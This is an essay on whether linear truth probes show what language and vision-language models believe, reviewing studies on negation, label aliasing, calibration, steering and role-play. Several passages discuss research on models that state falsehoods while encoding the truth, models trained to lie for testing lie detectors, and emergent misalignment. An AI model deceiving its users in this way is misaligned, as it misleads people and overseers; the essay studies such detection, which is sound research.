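A test with edited kitchen photographs could show that a VLM uses certain activations when it answers a question about a fork. It wouldn't yet show that the model believes anything about the fork. The claim that a model "knows" or "believes" its answer is wrong depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The probe predicts the truth on new data.
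2. It tracks truth, and not something that merely goes along with truth.
3. The model uses what the probe tracks.
4. That use has the marks of belief.

The conclusion is that the probe's output is what the model believes. So if the output is "no dog" when the model answers "dog", the model believes its answer is false.

Weaker conclusions need less evidence. An accurate probe is enough to support the forecast "the model will be wrong." "The model represents that it is wrong" requires an internal state that tracks the mistake itself and that the rest of the model uses accordingly. "The model believes otherwise" means that the model takes the sofa to be empty and that this guides what it does.

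### Predicting an error without a view about the answer

The first premise is often true, since many probes predict errors on new photographs, although they often fail on new tasks or models. But a thought experiment shows that little follows from this premise.

A difficulty meter that measures only how blurred a photograph is can predict a VLM's errors. If half the photographs are blurred, and the model gets 30% of its answers wrong on those and 5% on the sharp ones, the meter predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.72.

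But for equally blurred photographs, the meter gives the same reading whether or not the dog is on the sofa, and whether the model answers "yes" or "no", so the reading isn't a belief about the dog. Even when the meter indicates blur, the model's answer is more likely to be correct than the opposite answer, because the model is right 70% of the time on blurred photographs. *HALP*'s image-only probe could have been a meter of this kind.

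Yes/no questions hide the difference between detecting a wrong answer and identifying the right one, because there is only one alternative to a wrong answer. If the question is "What animal is on the sofa?" and the model answers "a dog", a high probe score for error doesn't indicate which other animal would be correct.

If the meter were part of the model, and the model wrote "I can't tell" whenever the reading was high, we could reasonably call the reading a kind of doubt. But someone can doubt an answer without believing it is false, as a person might when they look at a blurred photograph and say "a dog, I think."

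### Negation and other stand-ins for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether truth probes really track truth. They rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed for simple statements about topics such as animals, companies and science. The probes were small neural networks that took hidden states from LLaMA-30B, a text-only model. They did well on topics left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers:

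| Topic | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, with negations from the other topic in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50%. A probe unaffected by the negation would have dropped to about 18% on the science statements, so the negation did change the probes' outputs, but not nearly enough. The results in the last column are the most damaging, because those probes' training data also included the original version of every test statement.

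The same paper tested a method that needs no labels, which Burns and colleagues had proposed. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimise

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min[p(x⁺), p(x⁻)]²

The first term makes the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should if one statement is true and the other false. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The probes achieved a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the negation.

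More logical constraints wouldn't fully solve this, because many properties other than truth obey them. For any property P, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x is true and P) + Pr(x is false or not P) = 1

Labelled data have a related weakness. Statements that people can label with confidence tend to be true, uncontroversial and easy to look up, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would score as well on them as a probe for truth, and could score better if some labels are wrong. Similarly, POPE's annotators missed some objects, so a probe that predicted what annotators would mark could outscore one that was always right about what was in the photograph.

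Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, best defend the second premise. They used LLaMA-2 models and statements so simple that the models had very likely learned the facts, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy, even though the two kinds of statement share no obvious superficial feature.

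The probes weren't simply detecting probable text. LLaMA-2-70B's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. In a dataset of negated statements about cities, truth and text probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets like it.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". This may not matter much for hallucination detection, since users usually want to know what most people would see in a photograph. It matters more for claims about belief, because a model can contain information about what people would say without taking it to be true.

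### When the truth and the answer always agree

Sometimes the training data can't show which of two properties a probe tracks. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "there is a dog" only on photographs that the VLM gets right. The labels for "the photograph shows a dog" and "the model answers yes" are then identical, so training on either set of labels gives the same probe.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a text game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The task prescribes the true bit as the answer to an "ally" and the opposite bit as the answer to a "rival". A probe trained only on ally cases could be a probe for the truth or for the prescribed answer. In rival cases the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, so

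AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

One version of Gemma-2-9B gave the prescribed answer in every rival case. At its last layer, the probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both ally and rival cases recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the model had not lost it.

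These probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probes may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu claims only that the bit is decodable, not that the model uses or believes it.

A probe can be highly accurate on ordinary held-out data and still fail to track the truth in other cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally case correctly, but when tested on the same rival cases, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the other had 0.986.

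For a VLM, the two interpretations can be told apart only on questions the model gets wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B is right so often on POPE that a probe could do well by detecting only the model's answer. A researcher should therefore score the probe on the model's mistakes, about 1,220 of the 9,000 questions. On these, the model's answer is always the opposite of the official label, so the probe's AUROCs for the answer and for the object's presence again sum to 1. A probe that follows the model's answer will score near 0 for the object's presence, and one that follows the picture will score near 1. The test requires both false "yes" and false "no" answers, as well as corrected labels.

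### Better calibration or hidden knowledge?

Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that models "lie". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for a simpler explanation by comparing linear probes with the answers of two small text models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and the model's answers 61.8% on general yes/no questions, 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

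They found that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A calibrated predictor is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Suppose a model labels 100 statements "true" with a confidence of 0.95, while a calibrated probe gives each a 0.45 probability of being true and so labels them all "false". The model will be right about 45 times and the probe about 55 times. But the probe was close to undecided on every statement, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that the model knew the statements were false.

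The model and the probe rarely disagreed when both were confident on the first two datasets. Such disagreements were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The model's answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, so the prompt may have been poor. The probes also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on the general questions.

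These models are tiny by current standards, and the proportions could be quite different in a modern VLM, but the method still applies. Before calling a wrong answer a case of contrary belief, a researcher should check how far the probe's output is from 0.5. If the probe gives "no dog" a probability of 0.55, that is little evidence that the model believed there was no dog on the sofa. Even an output of 0.99 is the probe's confidence and not necessarily the model's, because the probe was trained to match the labels.

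### Does the model use a truth direction?

Marks and Tegmark also have the best evidence for the third premise. They gave LLaMA-2 two statements about Spanish words, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third to label. As the model processed the third statement, they added a probe's direction to its hidden states, scaled so that the probe would now rate the average false statement like the average true one.

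Let d be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. The effect of the change on false statements is

(d after the change − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that the change did not affect the model's answers, and 1 means that the model then marked false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. If d is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises d for false statements to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. They also ran the reverse test, making true statements look false.

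| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, difference between class averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference between class averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
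| Probable and improbable text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The direction in the first row came from statements about cities but changed the model's verdicts on Spanish words, as one would expect if the model used a general signal for truth. The first two rows also show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the direction it finds. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model one direction had about twice the effect of the other.

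The third row is a problem for this interpretation because a direction that separates probable from improbable text also had a large effect, even though it detects truth poorly. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in these Spanish statements, so part of the effect may come from making a statement seem more plausible. The task also only required the model to write TRUE or FALSE, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the same signal when it writes freely.

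There is at least a reason to expect a text predictor to develop such a signal. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. This is an odd use for a belief, because the signal would help a model continue a false text with more falsehoods. If a VLM worked this way, inventing a dog early in a caption might make it more likely to invent a lead and a food bowl.

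A belief should also change in response to relevant information but not irrelevant information. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by placing premises before a hypothesis. The premise "Four children are playing in some water", for example, supports the hypothesis "The children are wet." In one test on Llama2-7B with school science questions, a probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.92 after supporting premises and 0.10 after contradictory ones.

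The probe passed that half of the test, but random characters and unrelated premises also changed its output, typically by more than half as much as the relevant premises did. For probes trained on hypotheses without premises, the irrelevant text had about as much effect as the relevant text. Good evidence can change a belief, even the belief that New York is in the northern hemisphere, but a state that shifts this much after gibberish isn't behaving much like a belief.

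Schouten and colleagues also moved the hidden states of the premises along the probe's direction. When they made supporting premises look false, the probability of the hypothesis fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses a premise's position along the direction when it processes the hypothesis. However, they measured this drop along the same direction, not in the model's answers.

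### What would make it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Their examples concern text, but the conditions carry over to photographs:

| Condition | What it requires | A test with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Clear pictures of dogs and of empty sofas |
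| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "The dog is left of the lamp" and "The lamp is right of the dog" get the same reading |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | A probe trained on animals also works for colours and street signs |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Changing "dog" to "no dog" changes the caption, the count of animals and any advice about them |

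None of the four criteria, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, is enough alone to show that a probe has found a belief. Probes trained for accuracy failed on negated statements, and those trained for coherence detected only whether a statement was negated. A probe that measured image blur would work uniformly across subjects without measuring belief. Models also use a lot of information that nobody would call a belief, such as whether a noun is singular.

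High accuracy makes it harder to interpret a hallucination probe as a belief probe, because beliefs can be false. Suppose a mop on the sofa looks like a dog, and the model answers "dog". If the model has beliefs, it presumably believes that there is a dog. A belief probe should then report "dog", while a hallucination detector should flag the answer as wrong. The more reliably a probe catches such misperceptions, the less plausible it is that the probe reports what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by requiring accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs, and they leave detecting false beliefs for later.

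In their earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are nearly always wrong. The forecaster does very well by predicting the opposite. All the forecaster's information comes from the uncle, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys the stocks he recommends. A probe could exploit a VLM's regular mistakes in the same way. If signs of a table setting often lead the model to report a fork that isn't there, the probe can learn to treat those signs as evidence that the report is false, even if no state in the model means "there is no fork".

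Even an internal state that is accurate and that the model uses may encode somebody else's belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a text model, short stories such as one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague replaces it with almond milk while she isn't looking. Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. The researchers trained linear probes on the output of every attention head. Probes on many heads predicted what was really in the pitcher. Probes on a smaller group of heads in the middle layers also predicted what Noor believed, with over 80% accuracy.

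Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads in a direction that marks a statement as true for the character but false in reality. The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about characters with false beliefs, but fell from 95% to 85% on those about characters with true beliefs. Steering in random directions had no effect. So the model can use a representation of "the pitcher contains oat milk" without sharing the belief. Calling the all-knowing view the model's own belief, as Zhu and colleagues do, requires a further assumption, because the story itself states what happened.

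### Models that play a role

A model playing a role may say things it doesn't believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters. As Darwin, for example, it would endorse the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They used a truth probe to score false claims that the character would have accepted, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

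The study combined the probe with two behavioural tests. In the first, the model asserted a claim and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim. The study compared ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers with a more intensive method called Open Character Training. It also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

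| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke as the character but usually gave up the character's false claims when challenged. It defended true claims 65% of the time, so it wasn't just giving in to any objection. Prompting alone also changed what the model said much more than it changed the probe's readings. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow, while some kinds of training change what the model treats as true.

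This is the best evidence so far for the fourth premise, because the probe and the behaviour partly agree. Within a character, claims with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge. The defence rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one above. But the correlation was only 0.21, and Open Character Training produced about as much commitment as emergent misalignment with less than half the change in probe score. (The misaligned models faced different claims, mostly about harmful topics, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

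The probe may also respond to plausibility, a possibility Sturgeon and colleagues mention. After ordinary fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, far from the average score for false statements.

Researchers who want to test lie detectors need models that demonstrably believe one thing and say another. According to *Did you lie?*, most existing test models don't meet that standard. The researchers trained 13 models for that study, looked for the contrary belief in each model's written reasoning, and checked that the behaviour carried over to new situations. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie.

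### "No dog" inside, "dog" outside

Suppose a VLM writes "A dog is asleep on the sofa" about a photograph of an empty sofa, while a probe on a middle layer indicates "no dog". The probe has passed the tests with negated statements and with the model's own mistakes, so the model does encode the absence of a dog. Whether it believes that there is no dog depends on what effects this internal state has.

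In one version of the story, the state the probe reads has no effect on the model's output. When a researcher changes the state to "dog" and back, the caption stays the same. The model answers "one" when asked how many animals there are, and advises against sitting there when asked about someone with a dog allergy. This is unused perception, in which the vision encoder picked up the empty sofa but the information didn't affect anything the model wrote, so if the model believes anything here, it believes that there is a dog.

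In another version, the model writes the same caption but counts no animals, says the allergic guest will be fine and retracts its claim about the dog when challenged. Changing the internal state to "dog" reverses all three responses. It is then reasonable to say that the model believes there is no dog, despite its caption, especially if something explains the mismatch, such as a request to write a story or a leading question from the user. The model needn't be lying, since people can also say something they don't believe by mistake, as when someone says "Tuesday" but means Wednesday and turns up on the right day.

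However, follow-up questions can mislead because the model can process the photograph again for each one. If it correctly answers that there are no animals, it may have worked this out only when asked, so the answer doesn't show that it already "knew" this when it wrote the caption. The researcher therefore also has to change the state and check whether the different responses change together.

A real model may well fall between the two versions. The "no dog" state might control answers to yes/no questions but not affect captions. In that case, neither "it believes there is a dog" nor "it believes there isn't" describes the model well, and it would be better to say which state affects which outputs.

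None of this shows that the model represents that it is wrong. To do that, the model has to combine "no dog" with the fact that it has written "dog". A probe that runs before the model answers can't detect such a state, because there is no answer yet to be wrong about.

### Belief as a useful description

A deflationary view avoids much of this. On this view, a model believes there is a dog if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well, and there is no further fact to discover. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance", and Sturgeon and colleagues use the word "belief" in roughly this sense.

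On the deflationary view, we can say a model has beliefs if talking about its beliefs predicts what it will do. One argument for this view, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, is that people explained one another's actions by beliefs long before anyone could measure a brain. The view also makes it easier to answer the objection that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this objection confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce.

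On this view, the model believes there is a dog if it writes "dog", counts one animal and warns the allergic guest, whatever a probe finds in layer 20. The probe may still detect errors very well, but it doesn't reveal what the model "really" thinks.

The deflationary view is less helpful when a model behaves inconsistently or is playing a role, because several descriptions may then fit its behaviour equally well. Internal evidence can help to choose between them. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer internal evidence partly because they considered the behaviour of language models too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This reason is weaker now than it was in 2024, because observers can study much more behaviour when a model carries out long tasks as an agent.

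The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Herrmann and Levinstein also defend talk of belief on practical grounds. They count a state as belief-like to the extent that it helps to think of it as a belief. On either view, saying that a model believes the sofa is empty should help us predict something that the probe's score alone doesn't, such as how the model will count the animals or respond to a challenge. If we can predict only that the caption is wrong, we have no reason to claim more than that the model will be wrong.
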